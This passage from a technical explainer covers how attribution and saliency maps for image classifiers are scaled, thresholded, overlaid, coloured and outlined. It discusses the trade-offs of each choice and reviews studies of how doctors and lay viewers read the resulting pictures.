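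Shared limits also require computing attributions for every image in the set before drawing the first picture. A thousand images with 300 steps of integrated gradients each take 300,000 gradient calculations. The software can store the limits and reuse them, but it needs a new pair for each class or feature. The same photograph will look darker if the set contains many strong responses, so a caption has to say which images set the scale.

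histox, which builds on PAIR's methods, shares the scale in a simpler way. When a user supplies a list of images, it takes the largest upper limit and the smallest lower limit in the list and applies them to every image. This is much cheaper than building a large reference set, and suits a handful of pictures that will appear side by side. But one image with unusually strong attributions can darken all the others.

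### Scaling by how active a feature is

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, avoid the need for comparison images at the moment of drawing. Their classifier typically describes each class with five features out of a total of 50, such as a bird's red eye. For each feature, the network produces a coarse map M of where it responds, and a single activation f for the whole image. The usual way to draw the map is to divide it by its own largest value. They multiply the result by a second factor:

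m = (M / largest M) · min(f/μ, 1)

μ is the feature's average activation in the training images where it is active. If μ is 4, a feature with an activation of 1 reaches a mask value of 0.25, while one with an activation of 4 or more reaches 1. In one example, the eye of a bronzed cowbird is pale and hard to see, and the red-eye feature barely responds. The usual scaling would still draw the feature's strongest point at full strength, but the extra factor keeps it faint.

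The method needs only one stored number per feature, μ, which is useful only if images fall clearly into active and inactive groups. To measure this, Norrenbrock and colleagues fit two bell curves to each feature's activations and score how little the curves overlap, with 100 meaning no overlap. On bird photographs, their classifier scores 99.9 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 74.4. In an ordinary network, μ would therefore be a much less reliable sign of whether a feature is present.

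The cap at 1 also hides differences among strong responses, so activations of 4 and 40 produce the same peak. Within a single map, the software still divides by the largest value, so one extreme point can darken everything else, just as in an unclipped heatmap. The colour scale is not linear, so brightness is not proportional to activation. After blending the heatmap with the photograph, the software also divides the whole image by its brightest value, which can make the same activation look a little brighter on a dark photograph than on a light one.

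## Turning the map into a binary mask

A binary mask has only two levels: it shows some pixels of the photograph in full and hides the rest. The usual rule shows every pixel whose attribution is at or above a chosen percentile. If T is the attribution at that percentile, a pixel with attribution a gets the mask value

m = 1 if a ≥ T

m = 0 if a < T

At the 90th percentile of the hundred-pixel example, T is 3.8. The mask shows the one pixel with an attribution of 100 and the nine with 20, and hides the ninety with 2. A viewer can't see that the top pixel has five times the attribution of each of the other nine, or that the hidden pixels hold 39 per cent of the total.

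A binary mask also discards the overall strength of the response, as clipping does when each image has its own limit. It also discards the proportions between attributions, which clipping preserves below the cap. Squaring every positive attribution would change a heatmap considerably but produce the same mask, because the pixels stay in the same order. The mask would retain some information about overall strength if T came from a large set of images, as the limits in *Feature Accentuation* do.

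### A percentile fixes the area

A 224-by-224 photograph, a common size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. A mask cut at the 99th percentile shows about 502 of them, and one cut at the 95th shows about 2,509, whatever the network relied on. If the network relied on a spot of 50 pixels, the 99th-percentile mask shows the spot and about 450 other pixels. If it relied about equally on a tenth of the image, the mask hides nine-tenths of that region, and tiny differences in saliency determine which part stays visible. If it relied on nothing in particular, the mask still shows about 502 pixels at full strength.

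The table compares the hundred-pixel example with two other maps of the same size. In each of these other maps, every pixel has a different attribution.

| Map | Attribution shown by the top pixel | Attribution shown by the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hundred-pixel example | 22% | 61% |
| Nearly flat, all values between 4.5 and 4.7 | 1% | 10% |
| One pixel at 100, the rest near 0.01 | 99% | 99% |

Masks of the top ten percent of pixels have the same area for all three maps, because the percentile alone determines it. A caption that gives both the percentile and the coverage would distinguish the maps.

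### Pixels near the threshold

If the threshold T is 20, the mask shows a pixel with a value of 20.1 in full and hides its neighbour at 19.9, though a heatmap would give them almost the same colour. A slight change in the calculation, such as a different number of steps in integrated gradients, could swap which of the two appears.

The more pixels have attributions near T, the more the mask changes when T moves slightly. The hundred-pixel example has no attributions between 2 and 20, so thresholds of 5 and 15 give the same mask. If the attributions ran evenly from 1 to 100 instead, lowering the threshold from 91 to 81 would double the mask from ten pixels to twenty. *Threshold Matters in WSSS* (Lee, Kim and Shim, 2022) illustrates both situations with toy maps. The mask stays the same for any threshold inside a wide gap between object and background values, but it is extremely sensitive to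 the threshold when the map has no such gap and the object's own values are uneven.

Small changes to the photograph can also move pixels across the threshold. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to a handwritten digit and found that the predicted probability barely changed while the explanations varied considerably. LIME, which hides random combinations of image patches and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, was among the least stable methods.

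Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measure stability by counting how many of the k most important features remain in the top k after a change to the image. This count is the overlap between two binary masks of equal size. They designed changes too small for people to notice that greatly shifted the important areas without changing the label. Ordinary noise would rarely have this effect, and the count can exaggerate the change a viewer would notice. If every dot in a scattered mask moved one pixel to the right, the overlap could fall to zero while the picture looked the same.

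Pixels with equal attributions cause another problem, because a threshold T can't separate them. At the 95th percentile of the hundred-pixel example, T is 20, a value that nine pixels share. The rule "at or above T" then shows ten pixels instead of the expected five, while "above T" shows only one. If four-fifths of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit have an attribution of zero and the rest are positive, the 70th percentile is zero, and "at or above T" shows the whole image. Software that must select an exact number of pixels has to break such ties arbitrarily.

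### Speckle

Pixel attributions often vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, so the highest ones are scattered. Erion and colleagues note that attribution maps tend to highlight background pixels that seem unimportant. *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a newt photograph in which some established methods produced noisy attributions even on a uniformly coloured background.

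A binary mask turns this noise into speckle, isolated dots at full strength. Because backgrounds are large, even rare outliers can make up much of what the mask shows. Suppose 45,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph are background, and only 0.5 per cent of these reach the 99th percentile. They make up 225 of the 502 visible pixels, or 45 per cent. Each dot also shows only one pixel of the photograph, too little for a viewer to recognise anything.

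Blurring the map before applying the threshold removes many of the dots. Averaging over blocks of three by three pixels turns an isolated attribution of 90 into nine values of 10, which may all fall below T, while a solid patch of high values stays high. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) blurs maps this way before using them to locate objects. But blurring changes how the pixels rank, so the mask is faithful to the blurred attributions rather than the original ones.

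### Binary masks on a black backdrop

On a black backdrop, a black object that the mask kept looks the same as one that it removed.

The black ball on white is even harder to see with a binary mask than with a graded one. The graded mask left the unimportant background at a brightness of 50, so the ball's silhouette was visible. A binary mask that keeps only the ball turns the background black, and the ball itself has a brightness of only 10. The picture looks almost blank even though the attribution picked out the right object.

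Changing the backdrop works better with a binary mask than with a graded one. Each pixel has either its original colour or the backdrop's, with no blends, so a backdrop colour that does not occur in the photograph marks the hidden area exactly. Software can search the photograph for an unused colour before drawing. An outline around the visible region would also help if it isn't black, the default colour in Captum's function for drawing mask borders.

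### Fixing the share of attribution instead

A cumulative threshold fixes the share of the total attribution that the mask shows, rather than the number of pixels. The software adds up the attributions from the largest down and stops when the total reaches, say, 60 per cent. This takes ten pixels in the hundred-pixel example, 60 in the nearly flat map, and one in the map with a single dominant pixel. A smaller visible area therefore means that the attributions are more concentrated.

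The mask still doesn't show how strong the response was, and a map of faint noise will reveal most of the picture. A high target can also reveal much of an ordinary photograph, because reaching it can require including many of the map's faint pixels. Signed attributions need separate treatment, because positive and negative values can cancel in the running total.

Cumulative thresholds can be much better than other rules for finding objects. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, drew boxes around the regions that attribution methods highlighted in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared thresholds set by value, by cumulative attribution and by a multiple of the map's mean, and tuned each on separate images. Excitation backpropagation, a method that passes relevance back through the network, had an error rate of 46.1 per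 cent with a value threshold and 38.7 per cent with a cumulative one. The error rate of their own method barely changed, from 44.0 to 43.1 per cent, so it was more accurate than excitation backpropagation only with the value threshold.

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* reports a similar comparison on 2,000 photographs, with a fixed percentage of pixels in place of the cumulative rule. For nine of the ten existing methods, the fixed percentage gave the highest error of the three rules, even when the percentage was tuned. The error for integrated gradients was 0.44 with a value threshold and 0.51 with the fixed percentage. This would be expected if objects vary in size, because a fixed percentage makes the mask cover the same share of every image.

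### Ramps, nested thresholds and sliders

A soft ramp between two percentiles, like the one in *Feature Accentuation*, avoids the sudden jump at T. Yang and colleagues use a smooth curve for a similar purpose, to make masks for a network rather than a viewer. For attributions scaled to between 0 and 1, a curve of this kind is

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(a − c)))

where c is the centre of the step and γ its steepness. With c at 0.5 and γ at 10, attributions of 0.45 and 0.55 give mask values of 0.38 and 0.62. With γ at 100 they give 0.01 and 0.99, which is almost a binary mask. A gentler curve is more stable and preserves more of the order, but its partly visible pixels again mix importance with the photograph's brightness.

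Nested thresholds keep the sharp boundaries and add more levels. In the hundred-pixel example, showing the top pixel in one colour and the next nine in another separates all three groups of attributions. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) draws three nested regions in red, green and blue on photographs of birds, so the reader can see how far the region spreads as the threshold falls. Percentile thresholds, however, still fix the area of every band in advance.

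Researchers can also repeat an analysis at several thresholds. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) did this at the 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles when testing how well one kind of map predicts another. Prediction was limited for most image categories even at the 60th percentile, so the conclusion did not depend on one strict cut-off.

A slider lets viewers move the threshold and watch pixels appear in order of importance. A full sweep shows the order of all the pixels, and a numbered scale would also show their values. But viewers have to remember one picture while looking at the next, and they may stop wherever the result looks most sensible. A printed figure fixes the slider at one setting. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) compared binary masks, contours and heatmaps. They also varied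 the range of values displayed, which resembles moving a slider between fixed positions.

### When a task needs a region

A binary mask makes sense when the next step needs a region, for example to crop a photograph or measure an area. The most common case in research is localisation, which tests whether the highlighted region matches an object a person has marked. The usual score is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If the mask has 60 pixels, the object has 50 and they share 40, the union is 70 and the score is 0.57.

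In weakly supervised localisation, a network learns only from labels such as "duck" and then has to locate the duck. Researchers typically scale its saliency map to between 0 and 1, keep the pixels above a threshold and draw a box around the largest connected region. They count a success if this box and the marked box have an overlap of at least 0.5. The threshold is usually a fraction of the map's range instead of a percentile, so the area kept can vary.

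Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that this threshold had contributed to an illusion of progress. They compared later methods with class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that often highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. The later methods spread the high values over the body. At a fixed threshold, often 0.2, a more spread-out map can give a better box, but lowering the threshold for CAM may have much the same effect.

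Earlier papers had reported improvements over CAM, from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent, on a set of bird photographs. Choe and colleagues retested five later methods on three datasets and three networks, using the best threshold for each method and giving all of them equal access to marked objects for tuning. The largest average gain over CAM was 0.2 points, from 63.8 to 64.0. A blob in the centre of every image, with no network, scored 52.3. The threshold was only one cause of the earlier gains, since the original papers also differed in training settings and in how much location data they used for tuning.

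### What else moves the score

Scaling a map before applying the threshold can matter as much as the threshold itself. Kim and colleagues give the example of a map whose values run from −0.1 to 0.4. Min-max scaling raises a background value of 0 to 0.2, the common threshold. If the lowest value were −0.4, the background would rise to 0.5, and the box could cover nearly the whole image.

They tested several kinds of scaling on the bird photographs, using the best threshold in each case. With min-max scaling, CAM averaged 61.1 and Hide-and-Seek, which hides random patches of the training images, averaged 60.6. With their own scaling, which subtracts a low percentile instead of the minimum, the order reversed, with CAM at 64.3 and Hide-and-Seek at 67.9. A percentile threshold would avoid this problem, because scaling does not change the order of the pixels, but the mask would again cover the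 same share of every image.

No single threshold suits every image. Lee and colleagues found widely different best thresholds for photographs of dogs. In *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), 45 per cent of the maximum worked well for one radar image, but the best of three thresholds varied across other images. Choosing a threshold automatically for each image has so far brought only small gains. *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports an increase from 48.8 to 49.5 for CAM, and from 57.7 to 57.8 for its own method. Using the best threshold for each image would presumably help more, but finding it requires the object outlines that the method is meant to do without.

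*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions at three value thresholds. The table gives the average intersection over union for five of the methods. XRAI scores whole regions, and SmoothGrad averages the results from several noisy copies of the photograph.

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
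| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME rises from fourth place to first although its score never changes. It gives every pixel in a patch the same value, so moving the threshold can leave the mask unchanged. The figure of "over 200 percentage points" in Aksoy's summary measures a difference in scores, though the summary presents it as a change in ranking. It compares the score at one threshold with a combined score across 19 thresholds. For integrated gradients, the combined score is 33 per cent lower than the score at a threshold of 0.3 and 203 per cent higher than the score at 0.7.

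Aksoy recommends the combined score, which is the area under the curve of intersection over union for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. This removes the need to pick one threshold, but gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Because the range is only 0.9 wide, LIME's intersection over union of 0.157 at every threshold becomes a combined score of 0.141. Choe and colleagues report the best result at any threshold when objects are marked with boxes. When exact outlines exist, they use a score that combines precision, the share of visible pixels that lie on the object, with recall, the share of the object that is visible.

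A second threshold sets how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that overlaps of 49.9 per cent and 1 per cent both count as failures, and recommends reporting the amount of overlap as well.

### Scoring without a mask

Localisation can be scored without a binary mask. *Score-CAM* (2019) divides the attribution inside the object's box by the total for the image. If the box in the hundred-pixel example contained exactly the ten strongest pixels, the score would be 61 per cent. This measure uses the sizes of the attributions, but a high score is easy to get when the box is large. A flat map scores 90 per cent if the box covers 90 per cent of the image. *READ* (2026), which attributes the outputs of video classifiers, reports the share of attribution inside the box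 alongside the overlap between the marked object and the top 25 per cent of the map.

Neither kind of score measures faithfulness to the model. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a faithful map can localise badly if the model relies on the object's surroundings, and that an unfaithful map can localise well. Choe and colleagues give the example of a network that associates ducks more strongly with water than with feet, because photographs of ducks show water more often than feet. If its map accurately gives the water higher values than the feet, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

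## Heatmaps, overlays and outlines as alternatives to masking

A masked image mixes the attributions with the photograph so thoroughly that neither is clear. Sundararajan and colleagues instead use a standard from Tufte called layer separation, which requires the attributions and the photograph to be visible as separate layers. They want the photograph to stay visible because people often inspect it themselves, either to check what the attributions highlight or to form a fresh opinion. But viewers also need to see which part of the photograph each attribution belongs to, which is hard to show while keeping the layers separate.

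### A heatmap beside the photograph

In a heatmap shown separately from the image, the colour of each pixel depends only on its attribution, so an important black ball stands out as well as an important white one. A numbered colour bar lets the viewer read off approximate values. Some distortion remains because surrounding colours affect how a colour looks (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020, *The misuse of colour in science communication*).

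The drawback of placing the photograph beside the saliency picture is that viewers have to match places by eye. If a photograph 224 pixels wide is printed 5 centimetres across, a 2-millimetre error is nine pixels, which could be the distance from an eye to an eyebrow. Zhao and colleagues placed the photograph beside every saliency picture in their study, and added a larger copy with the object outlined so that participants could find it quickly. Matching grid lines on both pictures would also help.

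### Blending the heatmap with the photograph

An overlay removes the need to match places by drawing a translucent heatmap on top of the photograph. If C is the heatmap's colour at a pixel, x the photograph's colour and α the heatmap's opacity, the displayed colour is

D = α · C + (1 − α) · x

The formula applies separately to red, green and blue. Captum uses an opacity of 0.5 by default. Its default scale for unsigned attributions runs from nearly white (247, 251, 255) at zero to dark blue (8, 48, 107) at the maximum. Over a dark grey pixel with a brightness of 20 and a light one with a brightness of 240, the results are:

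| Attribution | Over the dark pixel | Over the light pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 134, 136, 138 (mid-grey) | 244, 246, 248 (nearly white) |
| Maximum | 14, 34, 64 (almost black) | 124, 144, 174 (greyish blue) |

The same maximum attribution looks almost black in one place and greyish blue in another. An unimportant dark pixel comes out slightly darker than the most important light pixel, so a viewer who takes dark to mean important would rank the two wrongly, and only the blue tint suggests the right order.

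Overlays fix the main fault of masking. Raising the attribution from zero to the maximum changes the displayed colour of the dark pixel and the light pixel by the same amount, about 120 in red, 102 in green and 74 in blue. In a masked image on black, the same increase would brighten the dark pixel by 20 and the light one by 240.

Overlaying a heatmap on a photograph lowers the contrast of both. At opacity α, the heatmap keeps a share α of its contrast and the photograph keeps 1 − α, so making one clearer makes the other fainter. At an opacity of 0.5, the photograph's edges remain at half strength, so a viewer can still mistake them for edges in the attributions, as in a masked image. A colour bar is also less useful than it is beside a separate heatmap, because each colour in the overlay changes with the photograph underneath.

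Some software varies the opacity with the attribution, so that unimportant areas show the photograph almost unchanged. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) does this in a tool for explaining weather-forecasting models. Weak attributions stay faint, and signed maps have a transparent band around zero. The overlay changes each pixel by α · (C − x), so when α varies with importance, the visible effect again depends on the photograph, and a pixel that already has the heatmap's colour doesn't change.

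### Why the photograph is often grey

Sundararajan and colleagues put their overlays on a grey version of the photograph so that viewers would not confuse the photograph's colours with those of the attributions. Suppose a heatmap that runs from black to pure red covers the colour photograph at an opacity of 0.5. A red pixel in the photograph (200, 50, 50) with an attribution of zero appears as (100, 25, 25), so its red value exceeds its green value by 75. A grey pixel would need an attribution of 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1, to show the same excess of red. A viewer could therefore mistake the unimportant red pixel for a fairly important one.

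When the photograph is grey, its contribution to red and green is equal and cancels out, leaving

D_red − D_green = α · 255 · m

If the photograph is grey, any tint in the picture must come from the attributions, and software could recover m from it. This works only if the heatmap is coloured, because a black-to-white heatmap would leave no way to tell the two layers apart.

Removing the colour from the photograph under an overlay can also remove what the network responded to. Captum averages the three colour channels, so pure red, pure green and pure blue all become the same dark grey, with a brightness of 85 out of 255. An overlay for a network that tells ripe tomatoes from green ones might highlight the right tomato without showing that it is red. Captum also sets no brightness limits for the grey copy, so the plotting library stretches it until the darkest pixel is black and the lightest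 is white. This gives a foggy scene more contrast in the overlay than in the photograph the classifier received.

### One-directional and two-directional colour scales

Unsigned attributions need a colour scale that runs in one direction, such as from light to dark. Zhao and colleagues used one that gets steadily lighter from dark red to yellow, so the order is clear even without a colour bar. Signed attributions need a scale that runs in two directions from a neutral colour at zero, with a different hue on each side. Koprolin and colleagues choose such a scale automatically for signed maps.

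Captum's default colour map for signed attributions runs from red through white to green, and its red and green are about equally light. Crameri and colleagues warn against this combination because about 8 per cent of men and 0.5 per cent of women have a colour-vision deficiency. Some of these people could see that a pixel mattered but not whether it counted for or against the prediction, so blue and red are safer.

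The meaning of red also varies between tools. It marks negative attributions in Captum and positive ones in GeoXplain's published examples, so a reader who moves between the two could get every sign backwards. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend stating on the picture whether it distinguishes positive from negative attributions and, if so, which is which. Crameri and colleagues want a colour bar on every figure that uses a colour scale, but Captum omits it by default.

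### The objections to rainbow scales

Many saliency pictures use a rainbow scale, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, used one to show which parts of a chart influenced models that answer questions about charts. They acknowledged the controversy over rainbow scales but kept theirs because it is the norm for saliency maps. Following the norm makes their figures easier to compare with earlier ones but doesn't resolve the objections to the scale.

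One objection to rainbow heatmaps is that the order of their colours is unclear. Kovesi (2015), in *Good Colour Maps*, explains that lightness rises and falls along a rainbow scale, which disrupts the order viewers perceive, and that false features can appear at cyan and yellow. In jet, a common rainbow scale, the lightest colour is a yellow at a mask value of about 0.65, while the maximum is dark red. In a black-and-white print, the pixels at 0.65 would therefore look more important than those at 1.

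Another objection is that equal steps in the data don't look equal. Researchers measure the difference between two colours by their distance in a space designed to match human vision. In its simplest form, this is

ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

where L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. A scale is perceptually uniform if equal steps in the data always give the same ΔE. Crameri and colleagues calculate that an uneven scale such as jet can misrepresent values by more than 7 per cent of the displayed range. Kovesi (2016), in *How to Design Good Colour Maps*, reports that many scales have flat stretches that can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the range. On such a stretch, mask values of 0.45 and 0.55 could look the same.

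Kovesi adds that uniform steps in lightness are the most important requirement for showing fine structure. This matters more for attribution methods that score individual pixels, whose maps are full of fine detail, than for Grad-CAM, whose maps show broad patches.

Experiments with viewers have had more mixed results. *Rainbow Colormaps* cites a study in which rainbow scales made people worse at diagnosing heart disease from arterial scans, but also others in which they performed best. To find out why, Reda showed people maps that differed in two competing ways, in their overall distribution and in small local variations. With colourful scales, people were more likely to notice the overall distribution. With a single hue, they were about equally likely to notice either, but were less sensitive overall.

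Reda attributes this to people dividing a smooth scale into named colours. By Reda's measure, jet splits into six categories and a plain blue scale into two. The boundaries between categories make large shapes easier to see, but small variations within a category are easy to miss. A rainbow scale may therefore be adequate for showing roughly where a network responded, but is a poor choice for finding small peaks. Reda did not use saliency maps, so applying the result to them is an inference.

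The best scale also depends on the data. Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measure the colour differences in the finished picture instead of those in the scale alone. For two neighbouring pixels, the visible difference is roughly

ΔE ≈ v(m) · Δm

where Δm is the difference in their mask values and v(m) is how quickly the colour changes at that point on the scale. They found that the ranking of scales changed substantially on data that bunched within a narrow range, as attributions usually do. In the hundred-pixel example without clipping, 99 pixels have mask values of 0.2 or less, so only the bottom fifth of the scale matters for them. In jet, that whole stretch is blue.

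One remedy is histogram equalisation, which stretches the scale where there are the most pixels. This makes faint detail visible but loses graphical integrity. In the same example, the nine pixels at 20 would get almost the same colour as the pixel at 100, because they rank just below it.

### Drawing outlines

An outline leaves most of the photograph uncovered and in full colour. Sundararajan and colleagues use outlines partly to achieve what they call morphological clarity, meaning that features have a clear form and the picture isn't noisy. Their procedure has six steps:

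1. Close the map, which fills small holes. The software replaces each value with the largest in a small window around it, then replaces each result with the smallest in its window.
2. Open the map, which removes small stray dots. This uses the same two operations in the opposite order.
3. Set every value other than zero to 1, which gives a binary mask.
4. Divide the mask into connected components, which are groups of touching pixels.
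5. Rank the components by the total attribution inside each, and keep the top N.
6. Draw only the borders of those components.

The third step works only if the faintest attributions are already exactly zero. In the hundred-pixel example, every attribution is positive, so the mask would cover the whole image and the outline would run around its edge. The lower cut-off therefore largely determines how far the outlined regions extend.

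Sundararajan and colleagues write that the last step makes the border by subtracting an opened version of the component. Opening a solid square with a smaller square window leaves it unchanged, so this would produce no border. They presumably meant an eroded version, which lacks the outermost pixels. Captum's function for drawing borders subtracts an eroded mask.

### How outlines lose small features

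Opening removes features by size and shape, however strong they are. With a window three pixels wide, it removes a patch of two by two pixels that have an attribution of 90 each and are surrounded by zeros. Every window centred on one of these four pixels includes a zero, so taking the smallest value turns them all to zero, and taking the largest value afterwards doesn't restore them. A patch of three by three pixels with an attribution of only 5 each survives, because the window around its centre contains no zeros. Opening therefore discards a total attribution of 360 and keeps one of 45. It would also remove a line two pixels wide, however long.

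Closing causes the opposite error. If a single pixel with an attribution of zero lies inside a region where every other pixel has 50, closing raises it to 50. The pixel then looks important in the picture, although the attribution method gave it a value of zero.

Ranking regions by total attribution can remove more small features. A faint region of 400 pixels with an attribution of 2 each has a total of 800, so it outranks a strong region of 20 pixels with 30 each, which has a total of 600. Only the top N regions get an outline, so if a retina has thirty separate small bleeds and N is 5, at least 25 of them get none.

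These losses matter for diabetic retinopathy because some of its signs are tiny. In a test by Sundararajan and colleagues, ophthalmologists generally preferred outlines, but they cited missed features in 31 of the 36 comparisons that outlines lost. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the clean-up removed small features. They also warn that a model may rely on a texture that looks like noise, and suggest making the clean-up a separate setting. Another option is to skip the opening and use the ranking to handle stray dots. A faint isolated dot has a small total and would rank low, while the two-by-two patch above would keep its total of 360.

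The outline can also cover a small feature. Captum draws borders inside the region, so a one-pixel border covers eight of the nine pixels in a 3-by-3 region, but only 76 of the 400 in a 20-by-20 region. Drawing the outline just outside the region would avoid this.

Like any binary mask, an outline also hides the sizes of the attributions within it. Captum has a function that prints a label at the centre of a region, and labelling each region with its share of the total attribution would restore some of this information.

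### Contour lines

Contour lines join points of equal attribution, as they join points of equal height on a hiking map. Zhao and colleagues drew five at equally spaced values, from a chosen base level to the maximum attribution, and coloured each according to its value. If the levels are 0.2 apart, a viewer can read the attribution of any point between two lines to within 0.2, which is much more information than a single outline gives.

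Contour lines can also be drawn over another coloured map without two colour scales clashing, so Koprolin and colleagues let users switch between filled heatmaps and contours. In one example, which explains a humidity forecast for Zurich, the background colours show air temperature. Red lines mark a region south-east of the city where temperature raised the forecast, and blue lines mark a region near Lyon where temperature lowered it. A filled heatmap would have hidden much of the temperature map. Koprolin and colleagues have not yet tested the design with weather scientists.

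Contours work best on smooth maps. Zhao and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which varies gradually across the image. A map with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels would produce a small ring around every isolated dot. The lines also crowd together when attributions are long-tailed. In the hundred-pixel example, lines at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 would mostly surround the single strongest pixel. Doubling levels, such as 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, would put three lines between the faint and middling pixels and two between the middling pixels and the top one. The steps between lines would then be unequal, so viewers would have to read the number on each line.

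### Switching between layers

A screen can show the photograph and the attributions alternately in the same place. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest letting the viewer click to switch between the overlay and the original photograph. The viewer can then see the photograph clearly in full colour and doesn't have to match positions between two pictures. Replacing the overlay with a plain heatmap also avoids blending the attributions with the photograph, but the viewer then has to remember one view while looking at the other, as with a threshold slider.

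In another of Reda's experiments, people distinguished patterns better when they could switch between two colour scales, and even inexperienced viewers could pick the more useful one. Software for viewing saliency maps could offer a colourful scale for the overall pattern and a single-hue scale for fine detail.

GeoXplain lets users change the opacity, the colours and the visible layers, and export the current view as an image. It can also save the attributions, with the method and the forecast they explain, so that colleagues can redraw the map with different settings.

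## How viewers read different pictures of the same attribution

Zhao and colleagues point out that most experiments on saliency pictures each use one drawing style and test how well the explanation helps people reason about the model. To isolate the effect of drawing style, researchers have to keep the attributions fixed and change only the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with eye doctors in 2019, and Zhao and colleagues with members of the public in 2023.

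### What ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues recruited five board-certified ophthalmologists and had two of them assess each retinal photograph independently. Each doctor first graded the plain photograph for diabetic retinopathy, then saw two saliency pictures side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported the evaluation. Doctors could also tick reasons for their choice, such as one picture missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

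The first experiment compared unclipped and clipped maps on 87 photographs. The doctors preferred the unclipped maps by about two to one. Unclipped maps more often missed important features, while clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The second experiment compared clipped maps with outlines on 51 photographs, and the doctors preferred the outlines, again by about two to one. Outlines missed features more often than the clipped maps did, and this was the doctors' main complaint in the 36 judgements that favoured the clipped maps.

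In both experiments, the doctors favoured the picture that missed more. They seem to have wanted an uncluttered picture as long as it showed the signs they considered essential. When it didn't, they tended to choose the other picture.

Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that they had probably clipped too aggressively. They set the upper limit at the 95th percentile, which shows 50,000 pixels of a million-pixel image at full brightness. The 99th percentile, which they used for the fireboat, would show 10,000. They also removed the faintest 30 per cent. The result is therefore evidence against this pair of limits rather than against clipping in general. It also does not rank all three displays, because the doctors had no time to compare unclipped maps with outlines directly.

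The only retinal case the paper illustrates differs from the overall result. Both doctors who assessed that photograph chose the clipped map, because the unclipped one missed or barely showed the features that mattered most for the diagnosis. The example fairly illustrates what clipping can reveal, but a reader who looked only at the figure would misjudge what the doctors usually preferred.

The sample is also small, because only five doctors took part. They made 102 judgements, two on each of 51 photographs, and outlines won about 66 to 36. The published error bars treat these judgements as independent, but each doctor made about 20 of them. If three doctors had always chosen outlines and the other two never had, the result would have been similar, about 61 to 41. Without a breakdown by doctor, it is hard to say how ophthalmologists in general would choose.

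Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would measure how accurately doctors diagnose with each kind of picture. Doctors could report that the pictures had changed their diagnosis, but the paper doesn't say how often this happened.

### Judging whether a map fits an object

Zhao and colleagues tested 90 people, 49 from the online recruitment service Prolific and 41 college students. One group of 30 saw Grad-CAM attributions only as binary masks, another only as contour lines, and the third only as heatmaps.

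For each of 60 photographs, participants saw nine versions of the same map in the same style, with different thresholds or limits. They picked every version they thought faithfully captured an outlined object, and the photograph's score was the number they picked, from 0 to 9. The researchers deliberately used maps that fitted the object imperfectly. A third spilled over the object, a third covered only part of it, and a third partly overlapped it.

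The type of display had no significant effect on its own. Participants in all three groups accepted more versions as the overlap between map and object increased, but the increase was about twice as steep for contours and heatmaps as for binary masks. The table shows the rise in the score for each extra 0.1 of intersection over union, the measure of overlap used in localisation.

| Display | Extra versions accepted per 0.1 of overlap | Average accepted when the map spilled over the object |
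|---|---|---|
| Binary mask | 0.44 | 2.63 |
| Contours | 0.85 | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 0.80 | 3.90 |

The results for a photograph of a polar bear suggest why. The map was bright on the bear's front and back and dim at its waist. One participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, apparently tolerating the dim waist and ignoring the faint area around the bear. Another accepted only three of the nine binary masks, which could split the bear in two. Viewers evidently use the magnitudes that a binary mask discards.

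The number of versions participants accepted did not differ significantly between contours and heatmaps. Participants rated contours as more mentally demanding, at 5.6 against 4.97, though the margins of error overlap.

People accepted an average of 3.59 versions when the map extended beyond the object and 2.41 when it covered too little. The ophthalmologists were less tolerant of excess, perhaps because an extra highlight on a retina can look like another lesion, while extra highlighting around a polar bear doesn't mislead viewers.

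### Maps with nearly binary values

Participants were more likely to judge that a map fit when its attribution values were nearly binary, with high values in one area and low values elsewhere. This effect comes from the attributions rather than the display, since drawing a map as a binary mask made people accept fewer versions of a well-fitting map.

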